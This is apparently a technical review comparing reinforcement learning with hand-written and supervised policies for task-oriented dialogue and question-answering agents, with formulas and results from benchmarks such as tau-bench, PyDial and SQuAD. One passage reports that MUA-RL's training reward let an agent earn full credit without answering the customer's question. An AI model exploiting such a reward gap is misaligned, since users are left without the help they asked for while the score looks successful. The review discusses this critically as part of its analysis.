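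An agent that searches a database can misunderstand what the user said. If it thinks the user said "comedy" but isn't sure, an ordinary database query uses the best guess and discards the uncertainty. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes KB-InfoBot, an agent that helps people find a film they half remember. Its "soft" lookup keeps the uncertainty by giving every film in the table a probability of being the one the user has in mind.

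For each slot $j$, the agent tracks $p_j(v)$, the probability that the user wants value $v$, and $q_j$, the probability that the user knows the slot's value at all. If the database has $N$ films and $N_j(v)$ of them have value $v$, a film $i$ with that value gets the score

$$\Pr(G_j=i) = q_j\,\frac{p_j(v)}{N_j(v)} + (1-q_j)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

when the column has no gaps. A further correction handles missing entries. If the user knows nothing about a slot, every film gets the same score and the slot has no effect. The agent multiplies the scores over all slots and rescales the products to add up to 1.

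A made-up table of four films shows the difference. The agent gives an 80% chance that the user wants a comedy and a 20% chance that they want a crime film. It gives a 90% chance that the actor is Bill Murray and a 10% chance that he is Peter Greene. It assumes the user knows both the genre and the actor.

| Film | Genre score | Actor score | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy with Murray | 0.8 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 | 0.18 | 62% |
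| Comedy with Greene | 0.40 | 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Crime film with Murray | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 31% |
| Drama with Greene | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

An ordinary query for a comedy with Murray would return only the first film and discard the 31% chance that the user means the crime film. The soft result keeps that probability, which indicates that another question about the genre is worth a turn. The lookup is also differentiable, so RL can train both the policy and the part that interprets the user's words.

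The agent either asks for one of six slots or ends the dialogue with a list of five films. It earns 2 if the right film comes first, less for lower places and 0.4 for fifth. A failure costs 1 and each turn costs 0.1. The policy network learns by REINFORCE. Dhingra and colleagues tested it with no lookup, an ordinary lookup and a soft one, each time against a hand-written policy that had the same information. With a database of 428 films, the success rates against the simulated user were as follows:

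| Lookup | Hand-written policy | RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Ordinary | 73% | 75% |
| Soft | 76% | 80% |

With soft lookup, RL raised the success rate by a modest two to six points on all four databases, the largest of which had 3,523 films. This comparison is cleaner than most from the period because the learned and hand-written policies used the same tracker and lookup. A fully neural agent, which learned to interpret language as well as to choose actions, reached 83% success on the 428-film database but did no better than the hand-written policy on the largest one. It almost always failed when trained from a random start, so it first had to learn to copy the hand-written agents.

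People at the researchers' institutions then held 433 typed conversations with four of the agents. The RL policy with soft lookup succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 80% in simulation. The hand-written policy with the same lookup succeeded about as often but needed more turns. The fully neural agent, which was best in simulation at this size, had a lower success rate and longer dialogues with real people. It had learned to interpret language from a simulator with a limited vocabulary, and real users used words outside that vocabulary.

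### Supervised learning, correction, then reinforcement

Because fully neural agents performed poorly at first, other researchers combined several kinds of training. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) trained one network in three stages to interpret the user, track the dialogue state and pick the next action.

1. *Supervised learning.* The network learns to predict the user's goal and the next action from recorded dialogues. For movie booking it had 100,000 of them.
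2. *Correction.* The agent holds new conversations with its own policy. When it misreads the user's goal, a teacher supplies the right one. These dialogues join the training data and the network trains again.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The agent receives 15 for a completed task and loses 1 per turn, and REINFORCE adjusts the whole network.

The second stage addresses a weakness of learning from examples. The recorded dialogues come from a competent agent, so they rarely contain mistakes. When the network misunderstands a message, it ends up in a situation it has never seen, where it is likely to make another mistake. Training on corrections of its own dialogues teaches the network to recover.

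The network identified every slot in the user's request correctly 84.6% of the time on recorded dialogues, but only 50.5% of the time in live conversations with unfamiliar phrasing. After 500 corrected dialogues, the live figure rose to 67.5%. The success rate also rose with correction and again with RL. Without the earlier stages, RL still had a very low success rate after 10,000 simulated dialogues. Using RL to adjust the whole network worked better than using it to adjust only the policy.

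Liu and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the agent after each stage of training. For each version, the workers scored every agent turn in 100 dialogues from 1 (frustrating) to 5 (optimal). The average was 3.99 after supervised learning, 4.38 after 1,000 corrected dialogues and 4.60 after RL. Here the network stayed the same, so the final 0.22-point gain is a fair estimate of what RL added to an already trained agent. But the rated conversations were with the same simulator that had played the user during correction and RL, so the "human teaching" in the title describes how the method would work after launch.

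### Language models that practise whole conversations

A language model already understands ordinary phrasing, so an agent built on one no longer has to learn this during RL, but its tasks have become harder. The usual test is τ-bench, which *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes as 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent has database tools and a set of company rules. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), revised both domains and added telecom support, where the customer can also use tools. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), an attempt counts only if the final state fully meets the customer's request.

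A good example of the training method is *MUA-RL* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), which they applied to Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Before RL, each model learned the basics by supervised training on about 2,000 synthetic conversations from nine scenarios. RL then repeated these steps:

1. *Sample.* The model attempts each task eight times. GPT-4o plays the customer, and the tools act on a working database. Each conversation lasts up to 30 turns. Because the model's choices and the customer's replies both vary, the eight conversations differ.
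2. *Reward.* A conversation scores 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. Nothing depends on which tools the agent called or in which order.
3. *Compare.* Each score $r_i$ becomes an *advantage*, the score's distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

4. *Update.* Training makes the words in conversations with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the others less likely. As in *MIMESIS*, only the agent's own words count.

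Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores do not differ and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. Lipton and colleagues had an earlier form of this problem with their DQN, and the supervised stage serves much the same purpose as their rule-based dialogues.

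In full, the GRPO update maximises

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of conversation $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip removes any benefit from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, so a few lucky conversations cannot change the model too much at once. The last term is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Over 25 passes through 165 training tasks, this amounts to about 33,000 simulated conversations.

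In τ-bench, an agent also fails if it leaves out facts that the customer needs, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this condition from the training reward because it made tool use harder for the model to learn. The agent could therefore earn the full reward without answering the customer's question, the same fault that made the *10 Cloverfield Lane* booking a failure.

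They also trained versions of the 32-billion-weight model with each stage left out, which makes it possible to separate the effects of supervised learning and RL. The scores are success rates on τ²-bench, averaged over four runs:

| Domain | Original model | Supervised only | RL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50.2% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 67.3% |
| Airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 41.0% | 45.4% |
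| Telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 28.3% |

RL added 11.4 points to the original model in retail and 17.5 in the airline domain. After supervised training, it added 9.1 and 14.3 points, respectively. These large gains are stronger evidence for RL than most of the experiments from the 2010s, because the network is the same in every column.

These results may overstate how well the agent would do on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, as many as the whole benchmark contains, so it had probably practised the τ-bench tasks on which it was later tested. τ²-bench keeps the same two domains, though with different tools and stricter scoring. Its telecom domain was new to the model, and supervised training lowered the score there. RL more than made up the loss, but the final model scored only 3.5 points above the original. The 14-billion-parameter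 model also gained 3.5 points, and the smallest gained 2.7. On ACEBench, which was also outside the training tasks, RL raised the supervised model's score from 76.6 to 82.5.

Results from 2026 also show gains from RL, mostly for small models with open weights. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 31.9 to 38.8 on τ²-bench after RL on a different task, predicting how the environment would respond. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), RL raised τ²-bench scores much more than supervised training on the same amount of data, with examples from a much larger model. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of conversations that a model produces when it explores.

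The largest gain was in speech. *SpeechGym* (2026) applies GRPO to an open voice model with 30 billion weights, raising its first-attempt success rate on the voice benchmark τ-Voice from 24% to 53%. The agent also took fewer turns, so the gain did not come from longer conversations. The test used a different simulated customer from the one in training, with different voices over a telephone-quality line. This is a stricter test than most of these experiments include, although it did not involve human customers.

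### Requests spread over several turns

In τ-bench, the agent must draw out the customer's needs step by step. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations and found them much worse at this than at answering a complete request.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" uses 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying a database and solving math problems, and splits each into pieces called *shards*. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one per turn, possibly leaving the melting until last. The right answer is 5 hours, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, but a model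 that answers before the user mentions the melting will say 3.

Another language model played the user and chose which shard to reveal next. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: complete, in shards over several turns, and with all the shards listed in one message. The list was a control for information lost in splitting the instruction, and models kept 95% of their original performance on it. When the same shards came over several turns, performance fell by 39% on average, and every model got worse on every task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on math.

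Laban and colleagues then measured ability and reliability separately. A model's score on its best attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success depended on how the conversation went. They tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their own wrong answer when the missing facts arrived. Reasoning models did no better, and their longer replies contained more assumptions.

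Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3. Restating everything in one final message raised it to 76.6, but a real system cannot know which message will be the last. Both scores were below the 93.0 that GPT-4o reached when given the complete instruction.

Revealing exactly one fact per turn is artificial, but when Laban and colleagues split 31 of the instructions into only two pieces, the two models they tried still got lost. The simulation favored the models in other ways, because the user always supplied every fact eventually and the conversation stopped as soon as a model answered correctly. The models are now several generations old, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, still describe the gap even in the strongest models.

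Researchers disagree about why LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversations, and the cause affects what RL could do about it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misread what the user wants. According to *ICPO* (2026), ordinary RL makes the problem worse because rewarding only correct answers to complete questions makes a model overconfident, so it answers vague requests as though they were clear. The paper's modified form of RL improved multi-turn performance by 75% on average.

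Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained a model on problems split into pieces, or shards, that the user reveals over several turns. The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, so it learns from the consequences of answering too soon. In some conversations the user never reveals the last shards, and the model is rewarded only if it declines to answer. Training starts with complete problems, moves on to two shards, and adds another each time the model's average reward comes close enough to its level on complete problems. The score on the lost-in-conversation tests rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of correct abstention from 33.5% to 73.4%. However, the reward for abstaining depends on the model writing a fixed word, so the model learns to wait but not which question to ask.

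Training without RL can also help. Chen and colleagues had models learn from their own answers to the complete version of each request, without a stronger teacher. Models with 3 to 14 billion weights recovered 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

For task agents with tools, the most recent measurement is less encouraging. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), simulated customers sometimes give incomplete replies. Warning the agent of this in its instructions made it ask follow-up questions five times as often but barely changed its success rate on ToolWOZ, another test of dialogue with tools. RL raised that rate by 16.8 points. But incomplete replies lowered the success of every trained agent, and on τ²-bench, agents trained with such customers did no better with them than an agent trained only with customers who gave complete replies.

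## Learned policies against hand-written and supervised ones

The apparent gain from RL depends on the baseline. A learned policy can do well compared with an agent that acts at random but poorly compared with one whose rules a designer has refined.

### A learned policy on the telephone

RL improved a working dialogue system with real callers before deep learning reached the field. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002; online copy 2011) describes NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. Callers had to give an activity, a place and a time of day.

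NJFun used no neural network, and its designers fixed the system's action wherever the right choice was obvious. The system learned only whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one that told the caller what to name, and whether to confirm what the speech recognizer had heard. These choices arose in 42 of its 62 dialogue states, always with two options, so there were $2^{42}$ possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. Designers can normally test only a handful on people.

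Singh and colleagues first ran a version that chose between the two options at random. In 54 AT&T employees' 311 conversations with it, they counted how callers reacted:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{times action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ led to state } s'}{\text{times the system took action } a \text{ in state } s}$$

They then computed the value of every action from these estimates:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

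Here $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for the action. NJFun received a reward only at the end of a dialogue, 1 if it had searched its database for exactly what the caller's task specified and −1 otherwise. The $Q$ values mean the same as in a DQN, but there are so few states that a table of counts is enough to estimate them without a network. The resulting policy opens with "How may I help you?", asks a narrower question if it has to ask again, and confirms mainly when the recognizer's confidence is low.

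A further 21 employees tried the learned policy on the same six tasks, in 124 conversations. They completed the task in 64% of conversations, compared with 52% for the random version, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). A looser measure, which gave partial credit, rose significantly, but the callers' own ratings of the service did not change significantly. On a caller's first two tasks, completion was 55% with the learned policy and 66% with the random version, a difference that could be chance. On the last four, it was 69% with the learned policy and 46% with the random version. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited practised callers because each person in the training group had made several calls.

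The 12-point gain is over random choice among sensible actions, which is a weaker opponent than a good designer. No callers tried a complete hand-written policy. Singh and colleagues instead searched the training conversations for those in which every random choice happened to match a given policy, since each of these is a fair trial of that policy. Expressed as completion rates, the results were:

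| Policy | Matching conversations | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by RL | 12 | 83% |
| Open questions, always confirm | 11 | 64% |
| Mixed | 13 | 46% |
| Narrow questions, never confirm | 11 | 46% |
| Open questions, never confirm | 15 | 40% |
| Narrow questions, always confirm | 5 | 20% |

The 83% completion rate overstates the learned policy's performance, because the algorithm chose this policy for its good results on these same conversations. With new callers, it completed 64% of tasks. The five standard policies were not chosen this way, and the best of them also reached 64%, though on only 11 conversations. The experiment therefore can't show that RL beat the best hand-written design. It does show why a designer might still want RL, since the standard policies ranged from 20% to 64% and Singh and colleagues note that experts did not agree on which was best.

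### Eighteen simulated tasks

The benchmark by Casanueva and colleagues compares learned policies with a hand-written one, using the same simulated users and state tracker. Its 18 tasks combine three domains with six environments. The domains are Cambridge restaurants (3 search slots), San Francisco restaurants (6) and laptops (11). The environments differ in how often the system misunderstands the user (0%, 15% or 30% of the time) and in how talkative the users are. Two environments also run without *action masks*, rules that block pointless actions such as confirming a slot nobody has mentioned.

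Four RL algorithms took part:

- *GP-SARSA* estimates the value of each action with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It uses no neural network.
- *DQN* is the deep Q-network already described.
- *A2C* is an actor-critic method with neural networks.
- *eNAC* is another actor-critic method, which corrects the direction of each update so that it leads more directly to a better policy.

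Each algorithm trained for 4,000 dialogues and then held 500 test dialogues, and Casanueva and colleagues averaged the results of ten training runs. These are the mean success rates over the six environments:

| Policy | Cambridge | San Francisco | Laptops | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 96.5% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| GP-SARSA | 94.4% | 81.7% | 66.1% | 80.7% |
| eNAC | 87.6% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% |
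| DQN | 91.3% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 72.9% |
| A2C | 72.8% | 38.2% | 34.9% | 48.6% |

The hand-written policy led the best learned one by 2 points in Cambridge, 9 in San Francisco and 20 on laptops. No learned policy had a higher success rate in any of the 18 tasks. GP-SARSA came closest, tying at 89.6% in Cambridge with 30% errors. It was the only one of the four algorithms without a neural network and had the highest average, so here deep learning and RL together did worse than RL alone.

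The averages don't show how much the results depend on the difficulty of the task. Each cell in the next table gives the hand-written policy's success rate, followed by that of the best learned policy for the task.

| Environment | Cambridge | San Francisco | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, masks on | 100 / 99.4 | 98.2 / 96.1 | 97.0 / 91.4 |
| No errors, masks off | 100 / 96.8 | 98.2 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 82.3 |
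| 15% errors, masks on | 96.7 / 95.1 | 90.9 / 84.6 | 89.6 / 76.6 |
| 15% errors, masks off | 96.7 / 91.5 | 90.9 / 81.6 | 89.6 / 72.7 |
| 15% errors, masks on, unfriendly users | 95.9 / 93.8 | 87.7 / 74.7 | 85.1 / 75.8 |
| 30% errors, masks on | 89.6 / 89.6 | 79.0 / 66.7 | 76.1 / 64.6 |

The masks matter because they put hand-written knowledge into a supposedly learned agent. Without them, eNAC fell from 94.0% to 65.6% in San Francisco, even though the system made no errors in understanding the user. The value-based methods declined less.

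The learned policies did better on one measure, the benchmark's reward, which is 20 for success minus the number of turns. In Cambridge, at least one learned policy earned more than the rules in the three noisy environments with masks. With 15% errors, DQN averaged 11.9 and the hand-written policy 11.0. DQN succeeded slightly less often, 93.4% of the time against 96.7%, but the reward formula implies that its dialogues lasted about 6.8 turns instead of 8.3. It had learned to accept slightly more failures in exchange for shorter dialogues, which this reward function favors. A user who minds a failed booking more than an extra question might prefer the rules.

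More training did not close the gap between the learned and hand-written policies. After 10,000 training dialogues, DQN's average rose from 72.9% to 78.5%, but eNAC's fell from 77.2% to 66.0%, possibly because Casanueva and colleagues had tuned its settings for 4,000 dialogues. On the laptop task, the best learned policy reached 66.8%, still 22 points behind the hand-written one.

All the users in the benchmark were simulated. The simulator and the hand-written policy both come from the PyDial toolkit, so the policy's rules may suit these users better than they would suit real people. That would make the hand-written policy harder to beat in the benchmark than in real use. The learned policies also had an advantage, because they were trained and tested on the same kind of simulated user.

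### Whether hand-written rules scale

Defenders of RL reply that rules do well in small domains but break down in large ones. Casanueva and colleagues write in the introduction to their benchmark that hand-written decision trees don't scale to larger domains and cannot cope with noisy input.

Their results on laptops show the opposite. From Cambridge restaurants to laptops, average success fell 7 points for the hand-written policy, 28 for GP-SARSA and 30 for DQN. The hand-written policy also resisted noise better in the large domain. When errors rose from none to 30%, it lost 21 points on laptops, while eNAC lost 27 and GP-SARSA lost 44. DQN lost less than the rules in the two restaurant domains, 6 points against 10 in Cambridge and 18 against 19 in San Francisco, but in San Francisco it had started from only 65%. A bigger domain gives an RL agent more states and actions to try, and 4,000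 dialogues cover them thinly.

Learned policies might still have an advantage in larger systems. The laptop task has only eleven slots and involves one kind of search, and Casanueva and colleagues describe their tasks as very constrained compared with those of Siri or Alexa. Rules for a system that handles dozens of connected tasks might take far longer to write and might conflict with each other in ways that don't arise in a laptop shop. The benchmark didn't test this, because it measured only how well the finished policies worked and not how much labor went into designing them.

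A designer can also make the learning problem smaller by dividing the task into subtasks, as Peng and colleagues did for their travel agent. Kwan and colleagues describe a related method, *feudal* RL, which Casanueva and others applied to dialogue in 2018. A first policy chooses a group of actions, and a second picks one action from the group. Each uses only the part of the dialogue state that it needs. Feudal RL needs less expert knowledge than dividing a task into subtasks, but it ignores constraints between the parts. In both methods, a learned policy can handle a larger domain because someone has built the domain's structure into it.

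### Adding reinforcement learning to supervised learning

Supervised learning is the other natural baseline, and a strong one. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (2016) trained a recurrent network to control a task dialogue. Supervised learning produced a reasonable policy from a small number of dialogues, and RL then improved that policy much faster than it would have improved an untrained network. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) also used a single network for both stages. RL raised its performance beyond the supervised level, especially when the system often misrecognized what the user said. Because the network was the same, the extra gain can be credited to RL.

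*Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to MinTL, an agent built on a pre-trained language model. MinTL learns from recorded conversations to track the dialogue state and write replies. The paper keeps MinTL's design and its training for state tracking, and changes only how it learns to reply. It uses MultiWOZ 2.0, a dataset of about 10,000 conversations in seven domains, and no simulated user.

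Since the recordings contain no reward for each turn, they first train a second network to supply one. It receives a few dialogues at a time, each with an automatic score $S$ for the whole conversation, and learns to give rewards whose total $J$ over a dialogue reflects that score. In the version with three dialogues $\tau_1, \tau_2, \tau_3$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{S(\tau_i)}{\sum_k S(\tau_k)}\,\log\frac{J(\tau_i)}{\sum_k J(\tau_k)}$$

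Suppose the three dialogues score 100, 60 and 40. Their shares of the total score are then 50%, 30% and 20%, and the loss is smallest when the sums of their per-turn rewards are in the same proportions.

Ordinary supervised learning pushes the agent to copy every recorded reply equally. Feng and colleagues weight each reply $a_t$ by its learned reward $R_t$:

$$-R_t\,\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far. A reply with a reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. If every reward were 1, this would be MinTL's original objective. An optional second part is a true policy gradient, which adjusts the agent according to the reward on replies that it generates itself. The results on 1,000 test dialogues were:

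| Training for replies | Suitable option offered | All requests answered | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (MinTL) | 84.88% | 74.91% | 17.89 | 97.78 |
| Weighted by reward | 92.77% | 84.28% | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| Weighted, plus policy gradient | 92.63% | 84.32% | 18.35 | 106.83 |

The combined score is the average of the first two columns plus BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the recorded reply. Weighting, which is still a form of imitation, accounted for 8.5 points of the 9-point gain, and the policy gradient added about half a point. Feng and colleagues also set the discount factor to zero, so the agent considers only the reward for the current turn. Any foresight comes from the reward network, which learned from scores for whole conversations. The weighting helped most when data was scarce. The best weighted agent scored 100.24 when trained on a fifth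 of the conversations, more than MinTL scored when trained on all of them.

The size of this gain is less certain than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues took MinTL's figures from its original paper instead of running it again. They also trained the reward network on the combined score used in the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what the metric counts. The test was also static, with the user's words taken from recordings. Ten people rated replies to 50 turns and preferred the new agent to two others, but both of those had also learned from rewards. MinTL was not included, so the ratings provide no comparison with purely supervised training.

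*Grounded in Reality* (2025) trained larger language models on recorded conversations to decide what to ask a user and when to stop asking. After GRPO, a model with 7 billion weights asked a good question 41% of the time, compared with 13% for the original model, and its accuracy at stopping rose from 0.16 to 0.93. A 32-billion-weight model improved over its original from 13% to 37% and from 0.52 to 0.88. In one of the paper's examples, the supervised version asks an irrelevant question, probably because its training data did not cover the situation. Direct preference optimization, an alternative to GRPO, failed completely on the 32-billion-weight model because a single signal of better or worse was too little to teach both skills at once.

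### Small policies and prompted language models

Since 2025, researchers who train small dialogue policies have had a new baseline, a large language model that follows written instructions with no training for the task. It resembles a hand-written policy in some ways, because a designer still writes down what the agent should do.

*An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-written and supervised policies with EIERL, a DQN that uses an evolutionary algorithm to explore. EIERL keeps a main network and three variants with random changes to their weights. In each round, all four talk to the simulated user. When one sets a new record for reward, all three variants restart from its weights. Otherwise, EIERL keeps the best variants and recombines and alters the others again. The main network learns from all four networks' conversations, which gives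 it more varied experience than it would gain alone.

*DyBBT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds its policy on a Qwen3 language model. In its fast mode, the model outputs an action and a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, or the system has rarely encountered that kind of dialogue state, it switches to a slower mode that drafts three plans and takes the first step of the best one. The fast mode learns first from examples and then by PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

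Both teams used the same three tasks. The success rates at the end of training were:

| Policy | Movie tickets | Restaurant | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 76.7% | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, choosing the actions | 41.6% | 39.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4, choosing and wording the replies | 25.6% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| EIERL | 85.5% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| DyBBT, 0.6 billion weights | 80.3% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
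| DyBBT, 8 billion weights | 89.5% | 83.4% | 85.5% |

EIERL beat the plain DQN by 9 to 21 points. Both used the same simulator and had their results averaged over five training runs, so the comparison is sound. GPT-4 did better than the DQN early on, when the DQN had barely started to learn, but was far behind by the end.

The figures for DyBBT are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues copied the other results from the EIERL paper but ran their own agent in a different software toolkit with its own simulated users. A 4-point gap between agents tested on different simulators is little evidence of which is better. The results on the three tasks also don't show how much RL contributed to DyBBT. In tests on MultiWOZ, the team removed the slow mode, the switching rule and other parts one at a time, but not the PPO stage.

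GPT-4's low scores reflect the prompt more than the abilities of prompted agents in general. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues published describes the task in terms of MultiWOZ, a different dialogue dataset, and forbids any extra words, which leaves the model no room to reason before it acts. On MultiWOZ itself, the same setup completed 8.0% of dialogues. AutoTOD, which also uses GPT-4 with no training for the task, reached a reported 84.4% there because its designers had the model manage the whole conversation instead of one module. DyBBT with 8 billion weights reached 84.1%, and a PPO agent 71.7%. These figures come from different papers, so they support only the rough conclusion that a small trained model and a much larger model with a well-designed prompt can perform about equally well.

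*Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026) combines a language model with an RL policy. The language model infers what the user has left unsaid, a checking step turns its guesses into slots and values that the database accepts, and the policy chooses the action. In simulated conversations on MultiWOZ and a travel dataset called Frames, this hybrid completed more tasks than agents built only on language models, although those agents chose dialogue acts more accurately. The paper attributes their lower task completion to unchecked guesses, which accumulate into errors over several turns.

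Few of these comparisons involved real people. Zhao and colleagues report results only from simulated users. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to complete ten sets of tasks each. Their agent succeeded in 84.7% of the conversations, compared with 68.9% for a PPO agent, and its average satisfaction score was 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4. But the paper's ethics statement says that all experiments used simulated users and also describes the volunteers' consent, so it is unclear how reliable the trial is. The volunteers did not test a prompted language model. Neither team included a hand-written policy, although none of the four RL algorithms in the PyDial benchmark could beat the hand-written policy on success rate.

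## Question answering and open conversation

In question answering and open conversation, RL competes mainly with other ways of training a neural network.

### Reading a passage more than once

A question-answering agent often has to find its answer in a text. A standard test of this in the late 2010s was SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a run of words in the paragraph, and the model must find where it starts and ends. Researchers report exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a human answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. People score 82.3 on exact match and 91.2 on F1.

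Some questions need more than one look at the passage because the answer depends on combining facts. Gao and colleagues give the example "Who was the #2 pick in the 2011 NFL Draft?" The passage mentions that Newton went first in 2011, and then that that year's top two picks, Newton and Von Miller, will play each other, so the answer is Von Miller.

A multi-step model imitates this rereading. The network first turns the passage into a memory, with one vector $m_j$ for each word, and sums up the question in a state vector $s_0$. Each step then works as follows:

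$$x_t = \sum_j \gamma_j m_j, \qquad s_t = \text{RNN}(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The weights $\gamma_j$ add up to 1 and are largest for the words most relevant to the previous state, so each step can focus on a different part of the passage. From any state $s_t$, the network can compute how likely each word is to start or end the answer. Some papers call these steps "turns", but they all happen inside the network, and the user asks one question and gets one answer.

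*ReasoNet* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2016) varies the number of steps it takes before answering, whereas a single-step model answers from the first state and a fixed multi-step model always takes the same number of steps. At each step, a gate gives the probability of stopping and answering. ReasoNet needs RL because stopping is a yes-or-no choice, and training corrections cannot pass backwards through it, as with an ordinary database query. The reward is 1 if the answer is right when the model stops and 0 if it is wrong.

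The training method scales each update by

$$\frac{r}{b} - 1$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward on that question, which is the model's current chance of getting it right. If that chance is 25%, a correct attempt gets a weight of +3 and a wrong one −1. If it is 80%, a correct attempt gets only +0.25. Hard questions therefore teach the model more when it succeeds. Shen and colleagues first tried a single average for all questions, but training was slow.

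### How much reinforcement learning added to reading

On the SQuAD test set, ReasoNet reached 69.1 on exact match and 78.9 on F1. BiDAF, a similar model that reads in one step, reached 68.0 and 77.3. This comparison cannot show whether the gain came from rereading or from learning when to stop.

Two later papers separate these effects by changing only the last part of the network. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Multiple-Turn Reasoning Strategies in Reading Comprehension Tasks*, used an improved ReasoNet. A month later, the same four researchers published a method without RL, the *stochastic answer network* (SAN), which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Answer Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared with RL on top of a stronger network. The scores are exact match and F1 on SQuAD's development set:

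| How the model answers | Shen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 67.8 / 76.7 | 75.14 / 83.37 |
| Five steps, answer from the last | 70.1 / 78.9 | 75.03 / 83.33 |
| Five steps, average of all | not tested | 75.26 / 83.22 |
| Up to five steps, RL decides when to stop | 70.8 / 79.4 | 75.36 / 83.36 |
| SAN | not tested | 76.24 / 84.06 |

In the earlier experiment, rereading added 2.3 points of exact match and RL added a further 0.7. The model almost always stopped at step four or five, so it behaved much like the fixed model. One likely reason is that the reward does not penalize extra steps.

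With the stronger network, RL's benefit almost disappeared. The RL version beat the one-step version by 0.22 points on exact match and tied it on F1. Liu and colleagues trained SAN ten times from different random starting weights and found a standard deviation of 0.14 in exact match. If the RL version varies as much, a gap of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

SAN always takes five steps, makes a prediction after each and averages them. During training it drops each prediction with a probability of 0.4, so the network has to predict well at every step and can't rely on any single one. Because the network never chooses when to stop, ordinary back-propagation can train all of it. SAN beat the RL version by 0.88 points, and even the worst of its ten runs scored higher. In their survey, Gao and colleagues report that dynamic models beat fixed ones but that RL training is tricky because it is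 unstable, and they present SAN as a simpler method that keeps the benefits.

RL looked more useful on MS MARCO, a set of 100,000 real Bing search queries with answers that people wrote in their own words. Five fixed steps raised BLEU from 33.65 to 34.93, while RL raised it to 38.62. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with their stronger network, but their one-step model scored 42.39, so a better network improved the score more than RL did on this dataset too.

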